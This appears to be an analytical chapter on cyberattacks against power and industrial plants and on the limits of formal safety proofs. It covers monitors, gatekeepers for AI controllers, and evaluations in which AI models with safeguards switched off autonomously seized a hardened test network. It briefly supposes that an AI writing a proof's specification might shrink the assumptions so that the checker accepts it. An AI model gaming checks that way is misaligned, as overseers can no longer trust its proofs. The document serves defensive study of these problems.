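| Saudi Arabia, June and August 2017 | Two emergency shutdowns of a plant | The plant later restarted | Intruders cannot reach the safety system |
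| Ukraine, October 2022 | A power cut of undisclosed size | Undisclosed | Intrusions and physical damage do not coincide |
| Poland, December 2025 | Operators lost contact with at least 30 wind and solar farms, and a turbine stopped elsewhere | A short outage at the turbine's plant | Commands get through, and sites fail independently |
| United Kingdom, July 2026 | A small gas-fired plant went offline | Four days, according to newspapers | Unknown |

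### Ukraine, 2015: ordinary commands from intruders

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders opened breakers at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine within about 30 minutes of each other. One company reported losing 30 substations for three hours. The fullest public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), published jointly by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute. According to this account, these were the first power cuts publicly acknowledged to have resulted from a cyberattack.

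The intruders operated the breakers through the companies' own control systems. Investigators also found malicious software on the companies' computers. It helped the attackers get in and slowed the repairs, but E-ISAC and SANS reject early reports that it caused the blackout, because it could not have opened the breakers by itself. Proofs about the control programs would have made little difference, since a correct program opens a breaker when it receives a valid command.

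A certificate normally assumes that the defender controls the operators' commands. When an intruder is in the control room, those commands become part of the input set W, as the thermostat's heater did in the earlier example. The engineer then has to check whether the grid stays safe under every sequence of commands the control room can send, and the answer depends on what counts as unsafe. One command may be enough to make the grid unsafe if the unsafe set includes customers without power, but the local network might never enter a set that contains only overloaded equipment, because a disconnected line carries no current.

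The blackout had little effect on the national grid. Ukraine's energy ministry put the undelivered electricity at no more than 73 MWh, or about 0.015% of the country's daily consumption. Spread over three hours, that is 24 MW, less than 1% of the 3,000 MW imbalance that the continental European grid's fast reserves must cover. A certificate for the frequency of the whole grid could have held throughout the blackout. E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on the national power system as low, but note that the three companies probably saw it as high or critical.

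Operators need remote switching for repairs and emergencies, but they could limit its speed. If a separate gateway let the control room disconnect only two substations an hour, an intruder would need about 15 hours to disconnect 30, which would give staff time to notice and cut the intruder off. But the gateway would have to be out of the intruder's reach, and the limit would also slow operators down if they needed to shed load quickly to save the grid.

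The timing also shows that an assumption of independent failures describes an attack poorly. If each of the three companies had one such outage a year at a random time, all three would occur within the same half hour about once in 100 million years. Storms make joint outages much more common than that, but the intruders caused these outages without a storm.

E-ISAC and SANS call the attackers "co-adaptive", meaning that they adjusted to the defences they met, but the evidence for this is mixed. Nobody reported seeing the attackers study the companies beforehand, so the analysts infer that they did from how well the attack was coordinated. The analysts also think weak defences would have let the intruders stay inside for six months or more. In one passage they describe tactics that varied from company to company, and in another an approach that was consistent across all three. The attackers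 had clearly prepared, but it is less clear that they changed their plans in response to anything the defenders did that day.

A worst-case certificate is equally valid whether the attacker follows a fixed plan or adapts, but a detector that catches a fixed plan may miss an attacker who has watched it work.

### How Ukraine restored power

All three companies restored power within hours by switching to manual operation. The attackers had tried to prevent a quick recovery by damaging computers and communications equipment, and at one company they flooded the call centre with calls so that customers could not report outages. The control systems took much longer to repair. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government alert now maintained by the cybersecurity agency CISA, the companies were still running their networks under constraints when the alert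 was published two months later.

Some guarantees last only until someone steps in. Ukraine's operators could step in because they knew how to run the network without its computers. A utility with more automation and fewer trained staff might take longer to do so.

Analysts differ on how far the case applies elsewhere. E-ISAC and SANS see nothing in the attack specific to Ukrainian infrastructure, though they accept its impact could differ in other countries. The energy researcher Indra Overland argued in 2019 that Ukraine was a special case, with dilapidated equipment, widespread corruption, an ongoing war with Russia and historical links that made infiltration easier. These views are compatible, since the same method could work in many countries even if Ukraine was an unusually easy place to use it.

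CISA advises companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". This is close to the idea behind uniform safety, which requires a plant to stay safe for every signal the attacker can send. However, CISA recommends contingency plans and exercises rather than a proof of safety.

The public evidence about this attack is unusually good. US officials interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations but could not independently review the technical evidence. Analysts at SANS, who were sceptical at first because industrial firms often blame outages on unrelated malicious software, saw some of that evidence privately. E-ISAC and SANS eventually gave the attack 5 out of 5 for credibility and 4 out of 5 for the amount of technical information available. Recordings of network traffic and logs from the field devices were missing. The US government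 publicly attributed the attack to the Russian state in a 2021 update to its alert.

### Ukraine, 2016: an attempt to disable protection

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation outside Kyiv lost power. The outage cut the city's electricity consumption at that hour by about a fifth. The utility switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018).

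At first the attack looked like a smaller repeat of the one in 2015. A later analysis by Dragos, an industrial security firm, found that the intruders had also tried and failed to disable protection relays at the substation. Dragos thinks the blackout was meant to be only the first stage. Operators would have hurried to restore power without knowing that the relays were off, and a fault could then have destroyed equipment or injured staff. Technical evidence confirms the attempt to disable the relays, but Dragos inferred the larger plan from that failed attempt.

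The relays matter so much to a proof because they can act before any operator could react. Suppose a cable is at 60 °C, is damaged at 160 °C, and heats by 100 °C a second during a short circuit. If a relay opens the breaker within 0.2 seconds, the cable reaches at most 80 °C. Without the relay, it reaches 160 °C after one second.

A certificate for this cable would list a working relay among its starting conditions, the set X₀. The 2015 attackers changed the inputs, but disabling the relay changes the starting state, so the certificate no longer guarantees safety even if every later command comes from an honest operator. In 2016 the dangerous command would have been the operators' own order to restore power.

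Defenders can test the relays before they restore power, but this prolongs the blackout. Speed may have helped in 2016, since the operators may have brought the substation back sooner than the attackers expected. If the relays had already been off, restoring power that quickly would have been dangerous. A planner could reduce this tradeoff by giving relays a status signal that does not pass through the computers an intruder is likely to control.

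Slowik notes that although the event seemed well documented, important questions remained open, including how the attackers reached the control network and what else their software could do. Anyone relying on the first accounts would have treated the event as evidence about blackouts and missed the threat to protection systems.

### Triton, 2017: an attack on the safety system

The clearest case of an attack on a protection system comes from a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. In 2017, intruders installed software, later named Triton, designed to alter the controllers of the plant's safety instrumented system, its last layer of protection if the ordinary controls fail. According to a US indictment made public in March 2022, the software caused faults that twice triggered an emergency shutdown. The first shutdown, in June, did not expose the intruders, but the second, in August, led investigators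 to them.

The security firm FireEye published the first detailed account in December 2017, without naming the plant. It said the safety controllers had shut the plant down because a check between their redundant processors failed. There was no explosion or gas release. The indictment alleges that the attackers wanted the plant to be able to run unsafely while appearing normal, and that they caused the shutdowns by mistake.

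An attack like this violates the assumption behind safety ratings that layers of protection are independent. The intruder can disable the safety system in advance, and nobody may notice until the plant needs it.

The safety system's designers had made it shut down when its processors disagreed without explanation, and this rule worked even against a cause they had probably not considered. Engineers could prove that the valves close within a fixed time whenever the processors disagree. The proof would cover any tampering that causes a disagreement, but not a malicious program that all the processors accept, which a more careful attacker would try to write.

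Shutting down is a good response in a chemical plant because the process usually has a safe resting state. A power grid has no equivalent, since turning it off causes the harm its operators want to avoid. This limits how much grid designers can learn from the outcome in Saudi Arabia.

Designers can restore the safety system's independence by keeping its network separate or by fitting a physical switch that blocks changes to its programs. The switch protects the programs only while staff leave it locked, so a proof that relies on the switch must assume that they do.

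### Ukraine, 2022: an intrusion during missile strikes

On 10 October 2022, intruders caused another power cut in Ukraine, on a day when Russia was firing missiles at infrastructure across the country. The security firm Mandiant published the main account in November 2023 and attributed the attack to Sandworm, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence and that analysts also blame for the 2015 attack. Mandiant did not name the utility or say how many customers lost power. As in 2015, the intruders used the control system's own functions to open breakers.

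The coincidence with the missile strikes suggests that engineers should include combined physical attacks and cyberattacks in the input set. A region that can do without any one of its power lines may still lose its supply if a missile destroys one line and an intruder disconnects another. Separate proofs for physical attacks and cyberattacks would not cover this case.

It is not known whether the attackers planned the coincidence. Missiles fell on many days that autumn, so some overlap was likely even without planning. The motive is irrelevant to a worst-case proof, but a planner can learn little about how often to expect such combinations from one example whose cause is uncertain.

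### Poland, 2025: thirty farms lose contact

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes the attacks in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The attackers damaged equipment at the substations that connect the farms to the grid. Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked an attempt to destroy data.

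The farms' output did not depend on the link to the grid operator, so a certificate for a turbine's local controls could have remained valid with the link down. The operator, however, needs the link to prevent overloads. Suppose a district's farms generate 90 MW, its residents use 10 MW, and the remaining 80 MW leaves on a line that can carry 100 MW. If the wind picks up and the farms generate 120 MW, the flow rises to 110 MW. Normally the operator would tell the farms to reduce their output by 10 MW. Without the link it can't, so a proof that relies on this command no longer applies, even though the wind has stayed within its expected range.

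In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays. A farm may run normally without some of its protection until a fault occurs, so continued generation is only partial evidence of safety.

CERT Polska reports that the attackers' access could have allowed them to interrupt generation too. From the transmission operator's perspective, the attack did not affect grid stability. CERT Polska also cites unattributed analyses indicating that the grid would have remained stable at the time even if all 30 farms had stopped.

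This is effectively a contingency study that treats the loss of 30 sites as a single contingency. That is a more useful test than the N-1 criterion, but the result applies only to those farms in that period. Nothing physical limited the loss to 30 sites. The farms shared much of the same equipment, set up in similar ways, and the investigators describe some of these practices as common in the industry. A planner should therefore ask how many other sites have the same weaknesses, and what would happen if all of them stopped on a windy day.

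The attack also gives mixed evidence of how adaptive the attackers were. They had been inside some systems for weeks, and suspicious activity at the large heating plant went back to March. But on the day of the attack, the destruction at the farms seems to have been at least partly automated, and it did not adjust well when a step failed. Such preparation is enough to invalidate the assumption that failures are independent. A defence that only had to counter the attackers in real time would have faced an easier opponent than the theory allows for.

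### The second Polish plant

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack missing from the first report. Attackers had also struck a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents. A steam turbine and the equipment that treats water for the plant's own use stopped, interrupting the combined production of heat and electricity. Operators reacted quickly, the outage was short, and residents did not lose their heating.

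Whether this counts as a safety failure again depends on the unsafe set. The plant stayed safe if the set contains only states in which residents have no heat, but it failed if the set includes any unplanned stop of the turbine. The good outcome also depended on the operators' response, which a certificate for the automatic controls alone would not have covered. To cover it, a certificate would have needed a limit on how long the operators could take.

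The investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in. Part of the cause was a network configuration that let devices communicate unnecessarily. CERT Polska found in surveys that organisations in Poland commonly used this configuration, and believes it is widespread in other countries. As with the farms, operators who had treated their sites as separate shared the same weakness.

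The attackers' actions erased part of the logs, and CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the earlier and later activity at the large heating plant came from the same group. But it concluded that one attacker was behind all the attacks of 29 December.

Analysts and governments have linked the attack on Poland's power grid to different Russian state agencies. In January 2026, the security firm ESET linked the destructive software to Sandworm with medium confidence. In July, the UK and the EU formally attributed the attack to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026).

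Knowing who was responsible would help defenders judge what to expect, though it would not change which assumptions failed. If it was Sandworm, the same group has been learning from attacks on power grids for ten years. If it was the FSB, at least two Russian agencies are now willing to sabotage power grids.

### United Kingdom, 2026: a plant offline for four days

In August 2026, the *Telegraph* reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026) describes it as a small plant of the kind that runs only a few hours a week, for example when there is little wind. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a small generator. He added that "nobody lost power", as quoted in Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts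 UK energy generator for four days* (2026).

The government has not named the plant, explained how the attackers got in or formally blamed anyone. The duration and the link to Iran come from newspapers, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*.

It is therefore impossible to match this incident to a particular assumption. The attackers may have ordered the plant to stop, using an input that a proof would assume only the operator controls. They may have damaged a controller, so that it no longer ran the program covered by the proof. Or the owner may have found an intruder, shut the plant down as a precaution and spent the four days checking it carefully. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) quotes the security consultant James Griffiths, who thinks four days could even be a fairly quick recovery, depending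 on the scale of the attack.

The effect on the grid was negligible. A plant that runs for six hours a week would miss about three and a half hours of generation in an average four-day period, which is minor for a grid that can survive the loss of its largest generator. But those hours could matter more if an attacker chose a calm, cold week, and Britain has dozens of similar plants. Fifty plants of 20 MW each would supply 1,000 MW, as much as a large power station. Dan Bird of the security firm Horizon3.ai warns in Zorz's article that a future attack could hit several small operators at once.

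Attacks on American water utilities in the same month show that this concern is realistic. Intruders disrupted dozens of plants, causing floods and a loss of water pressure, and some authorities told customers to boil their water. Most or all of the attacks involved internet-connected industrial controllers, according to reports that The Next Web cites. The utilities were separate organisations with separate equipment, so a planner might have treated their failures as independent. US agencies blamed Iran, but no official has said whether the British incident was connected.

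### What case reports leave out

These incidents are a poor sample of attacks because they include only those that became public. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts on power plants and 10 succeed. If all 10 successes but only 5 of the 90 failures become public, two-thirds of the 15 publicly known attacks succeeded, even though the true success rate is 10%.

Several failed attempts are known only because someone chose to disclose them. Three of the six Ukrainian organisations that the US team interviewed in 2016 had suffered intrusions with no effect on their operations. In April 2022, Ukraine announced that it had stopped an attack with software similar to that used near Kyiv in 2016. The indictment in the Triton case alleges that in 2018 the same conspirators tried to break into a US company that owned similar refineries, an attempt the public learned of four years later.

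Successful attacks can also go unreported, which biases the record in the other direction. The British plant was well below the size at which operators are legally required to report cyber incidents, according to a government source quoted by the *Telegraph*. Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security firm Huntress argues that such thresholds could lead people to underestimate how often attackers target or compromise small energy companies (Muncaster, 2026, *Wake-Up Call for CNI After Iranian Attack Shuts Down UK Power Plant*). Huntress sells security services, but the argument is sound. The long delay before anyone discovered the intruders in Saudi Arabia suggests that victims may also mistake an attack for a breakdown.

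The UK's National Cyber Security Centre handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and linked about 75% of them to hostile states, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure*. That total does not separate out the incidents that reached equipment controlling a physical process. A British government risk assessment put the chance of a serious and successful attack on domestic infrastructure at between 5% and 25%. A planner who multiplied that probability by the cost of a blackout would get a fivefold range for how much protection is worth buying.

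Even well-documented incidents usually lack the data needed to test a certificate. An engineer checking whether the disturbances in the earlier tank had stayed within their limit would need trustworthy level readings from throughout the attack and a record of which program was running. In Ukraine in 2015, investigators had no logs from the field devices. In Poland, the attackers erased much of the evidence. Without these records, analysts can often tell that assumptions failed, but not by how much or in what order.

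The largest gap concerns certificates themselves. If each attack on a certified controller succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of seeing n failed attacks in a row would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 300 attacks on a certified controller had all failed, a success rate above 1% would be hard to believe, because at 1% the probability of 300 straight failures is only about 5%. The incidents described here include no known attack on a certified controller. With no attempts there would be no successes, whatever the success rate, so the absence of a known failure is no evidence that certificates work. A long run of failed attacks would also be weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and the next attempt may be better.

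## AI systems as controllers and as attackers

The controllers in the earlier proofs follow rules that an engineer wrote and can read. Some newer controllers are neural networks, whose rules come from training and may involve thousands of numbers. Engineers can still prove things about these networks, but can easily prove something weaker than safety. AI also makes attacks easier, and may make proofs easier too.

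### A neural network in the control loop

A neural network turns measurements into commands through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In a common design, called ReLU, the unit outputs this sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until the commands work well on the training examples.

To verify a neural network controller in closed loop, a tool takes a set of possible states, bounds the network's commands over that set, feeds both into the plant model to get the next set, and repeats. This is the usual reachable-set calculation with the added step of bounding the network's commands.

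Suppose a tank's level is x centimetres from its target. Each minute the network's command u and a disturbance w both move it:

x⁺ = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 1

u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x)

Harm begins at 12 cm from the target. If x starts between −4 and 4, each unit outputs between 0 and 4, so u is between −2 and 2. Adding the extremes gives a range of ±7 after one minute, ±11.5 after two and ±18.25 after three. The last range exceeds the 12 cm limit, but this is a false alarm because the calculation combined a high level with a command to add water, a combination this network never produces.

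The tool can avoid the error by treating positive and negative x separately. In each case only one unit is active and the command is exactly −0.5x, so x⁺ = 0.5x + w, which lies between −3 and 3. This is within the starting range, so the level always stays within 4 cm of the target, whatever disturbances an adaptive adversary picks within the bound.

Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks, because each unit whose sum could be positive or negative may double the number of cases. Fifty such units could produce about 10¹⁵ cases, so tools often use looser bounds instead.

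Swapping the signs in the network gives u = 0.5x. For the same starting levels, the commands still lie between −2 and 2, but the controller now adds water when the level is already high. Starting at 4 cm, the level can reach 18.25 cm in three minutes. Checking the range of the network's outputs is therefore not enough to distinguish the dangerous controller from the good one, and the calculation must include the plant.

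### What a 2024 grid proof covered

*Smart Grid Security* (Maiti and Dey, 2024) combines a learned grid defender with formal verification. Maiti and Dey used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, to train the defender to disconnect loads, cut generation and open lines in response to attacks. They tested it on real-time simulations of standard networks with 14, 37 and 39 buses. The simulated attackers switched household appliances, falsified measurements or opened breakers.

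In the main tests, the agent kept the generators' average frequency at or close to the normal range of 59.5 to 60.5 Hz. With the model's conventional protection, the frequency drifted far enough to damage customers' equipment. In one attack on the 39-bus network, the conventional scheme disconnected all the generation after 2.5 seconds, whereas the agent disconnected 15% after 1.1 seconds. With large errors in the model's data about power lines, the frequency left the normal range but stayed between 58 and 62 Hz.

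These results are encouraging, but the formal verification adds less than the word "verified" suggests. The tool computed the network's outputs for a set of observations, with frequencies up to 80 Hz, and checked whether those outputs overlapped with a set of unsafe frequencies. But the outputs are commands to breakers and generators, and the procedure has no grid model to calculate the frequencies those commands would produce. The check is closer to confirming that u lies between −2 and 2 than to proving that the tank cannot overflow.

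The team also changed the unsafe set. When they counted any frequency outside 59.5 to 60.5 Hz as unsafe, the tool found counterexamples. They then widened the allowed range to 58 to 62 Hz, because equipment damage begins outside it, and the tool found none. Equipment damage is a reasonable definition of harm, but the wider range includes some serious emergencies. For example, conventional protection disconnects all generation immediately at 61.8 Hz, according to the paper's list of protection settings.

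Maiti and Dey acknowledge that they trained the agent against only one kind of attack at a time, so it may respond badly to a coordinated attack that combines several. Their claim that the agent prevents equipment damage "under all attack scenarios" therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

Engineers can also avoid analysing the network at all by putting a simpler device between it and the plant. In one arrangement, a runtime monitor checks each command and a backup controller takes over when necessary. In the tank, suppose the backup can move the level by up to 2 cm a minute. The monitor lets the network's command through only if

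|x + u| ≤ 11

The disturbance can then take the level to 12 cm at most, and the backup can always bring it back from there. The proof does not depend on the size of the network. But it holds only if the reading of x is correct and an intruder cannot rewrite the monitor.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want advanced AI systems to carry guarantees of the same general form as a plant's certificate. Their framework has three parts:

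| Part | Purpose | Counterpart in a plant's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI system and its surroundings may behave | The equations, the starting states X₀ and the input set W |
| Safety specification | States which outcomes are acceptable | The unsafe set |
| Verifier | Provides evidence that the system meets the specification in the model | The reachability tool or proof checker |

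The guarantee must be quantitative but need not be absolute. For example, it could limit how much an AI system raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. If a grid has a 2% chance of an overload on a given day without the system, the specification might allow at most 2.1% with it.

The British research agency ARIA is backing this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, first led by David Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for allowing powerful AI to act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced faster than expected, and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore moved £18 million from training specialised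 AI systems to building proof tools, and its applications now start with cybersecurity.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* confirms that the agency dropped a planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications, which makes the programme less likely to produce evidence about physical plants soon. Existing projects will run to completion. The revised plan still includes energy and industrial control as later targets, but the programme ends in late 2027.

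ARIA also funds work on Britain's electricity grid. Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that the grid will have to handle millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, too many for one central computer to schedule. Learning agents could coordinate them, but grid operators are reluctant to adopt agents without safety guarantees. The project aims to provide "safeguarded" agents that operators can trust, according to the University of Oxford (2025).

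A guarantee for each device separately would not be enough. If a million 7 kW car chargers used the same learned rule and it switched them all on at once, demand would rise by 7,000 MW, more than twice the sudden imbalance that continental Europe's fast reserve must cover. An independent review for the UK government, led by Lucy Yu (2025), recommends clear rules for governing AI in electricity networks as it becomes more autonomous.

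### Whether the world model can be good enough

The world model is probably the weakest part of guaranteed safe AI. A perfect verifier doesn't help if the model leaves out the event that causes the harm, as the model in the WPA2 proof did. The tank's model fits on one line, but a model for a general-purpose AI system might have to cover people, other software and attackers who study the model.

Learning the model from data does not remove this problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey, argues that accurate predictions alone cannot establish that a world model is safe to use. Errors in observations, memory or predicted dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions, and can persist when the model updates. If a learned model predicts the tank's level to within 0.1 cm in 99.9% of minutes, the error could still be any size for about ten minutes a week, and an attacker can try to create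 the conditions in which the model fails.

Supporters of the approach have a good answer to part of this. Dalrymple and colleagues do not ask for a complete model of the world. They ask for one that covers every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution by allowing more than can really happen. In the neural tank, let e be the model's error each minute, with |e| ≤ ε. Then

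x⁺ = 0.5x + w + e

and a level that starts near the target stays within 2(1 + ε) cm of it. This is no more than 12 cm as long as ε is at most 5. The proof therefore tolerates a model that is wrong by up to 5 cm a minute, which is five times the disturbance itself, provided that someone can justify the limit on the error.

This answer works best for physical plants, where the size of a pipe or a pump limits what any attacker can do. Such limits are much harder to find for an AI system that writes software or advises people. If a cautious model of human behavior includes every possible response to advice, almost any advice could lead to harm, and the verifier would approve nothing useful.

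Ammann accepts that as AI does more of the proof work, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions, as well as monitors that compare the model with what actually happens. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further and proposes that agents keep refining their models as they act, while keeping them in a form that verification tools can analyse. This could correct accidental errors in the model, but if an attacker controls some of the observations, the agent may learn a false model.

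There is also some practical evidence that formally verified software can withstand attacks. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which such software, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood a test team's sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This partly fills a gap in the incident reports, which include no known attack on a certified controller. However, the result concerns keeping intruders out of software and does not show that a physical process stays safe once they are in.

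### AI agents as attackers

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from its hardest test network so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models took over the network without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs:

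| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

If the model's true success rate were 78%, it would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

The network was a serious test because it had strong security controls, the National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design, and AISI had not planted a way in. The models received only a goal and carried out original security research to reach it. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier test networks.

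*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other conditions that made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no person or AI system responded to the intrusion, one of the Windows protections was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. However, AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the models' results.

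AISI says its findings support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' cyber abilities. A model can reach this threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. These results may not conflict, because the evaluations used different targets, and together they suggest that good defences still help.

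Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates the office and research network of a fictional company, not a power plant. AISI has published results on industrial control from another simulation, Cooling Tower. In April 2026, Anthropic's model failed to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI describes its test networks at that time as small and undefended, with the attacker already inside.

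A success rate of 30% is still a serious problem if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 97%. A defender who detects and blocks the first attempt could greatly reduce that chance, which is one reason the lack of active defenders in these tests matters.

The consultancy Booz Allen has tested AI models on physical industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when blocked, and moved equipment. This is more direct evidence about industrial systems than tests on a simulated office network. But moving equipment does not necessarily make a plant unsafe, and none of these tests examined whether a certificate would have held.

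AI weakens safety assumptions that depend on attackers having limited time or skill, but not proofs that rely on physical limits such as a narrow pipe or a small pump, because a worst-case certificate already assumes the best possible attacker. In the Polish attacks, the partly automated destruction adapted poorly when a step failed. An AI agent that could diagnose the failure and try something else would be much more adaptive.

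Coordinated attacks may also become cheaper. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, one run against each of 30 networks like AISI's would cost about $5,000 in model usage. Real sites would differ, and an attacker might not have access to a model without safeguards. Even so, planners should no longer rely on a shortage of skilled attackers to limit how many sites can fail together. Physical separation and manual controls are a better basis for assuming such a limit.

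### What AI changes for proofs

Ammann notes that the effort of proving a system correct has historically grown too fast with the system's size. The Safeguarded AI programme is building tools meant to change this by letting many AI agents search for proofs in parallel. A small, separate checker verifies each proof, so nobody has to trust the agents blindly.

There is plenty of room to speed up safety proofs, since the SWaT proofs about three water tanks took a team several months. An engineer with a new plant usually has no proof to follow and must first find a barrier function or an invariant.

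AI could help with that search. Ammann proposes neural certificates, in which a trained network plays the role of, for example, a barrier function. Finding a suitable function may be very hard, but checking one is often much easier. For the neural tank, someone might propose

B(x) = x² − 16

which is zero or negative when the level is within 4 cm of the target. To check it, we only need to confirm that |x| ≤ 4 implies |0.5x + w| ≤ 3. A bad suggestion from an AI system wastes some time, but a sound checker will reject it.

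If proofs took less work, engineers could also examine many more attacks. SWaT's three tanks have six actuators, which form 15 possible pairs, and Castellanos and colleagues offered no general guarantee for any pair. AI agents could try to prove each pair safe or find a counterexample. The owner could then see which pairs most need separate protection. Engineers could also redo a proof whenever the control program changes, instead of relying on an outdated one.

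The same tools could also make the programs themselves less work to verify. Ammann lists industrial process control, power electronics and water treatment among the possible applications. ARIA's 2026 funding call asked some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. This combination is sensible because the attacking teams can look for attack routes that the proofs don't cover.

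The effort needed to get a theorem's assumptions right will fall much less. Unlike a theorem in pure mathematics, a theorem about a waterworks depends on measured flow rates and valve delays, and on a judgement about which devices an intruder might control. If any of these is wrong, a longer or faster proof doesn't help.

Suppose a certificate takes six months to produce, with four spent on proofs and two on measuring the plant and agreeing on the assumptions. If AI makes the proofs ten times faster, the project still takes 2.4 months. Even if the proofs took no time, it would take two months.

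Letting AI write the model and the specification as well would save more time, but the AI could then leave out a valve or shrink the input set. Either change usually makes a theorem easier to prove, and the checker will accept the result. Someone other than the system that wrote the proof should therefore review the proof's assumptions. Ammann leaves open how much engineers can gain from AI in this work, because that depends on how reliable and well aligned the systems are.

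AI could make the review easier by searching plant data for behaviour that the model rules out. It could also use the abilities that AISI measured to test whether an intruder can cross from the office network to a controller that the proof assumes is unreachable. But a person still has to time the real valve, confirm its maximum flow and check that the switch protecting the safety controller is locked.
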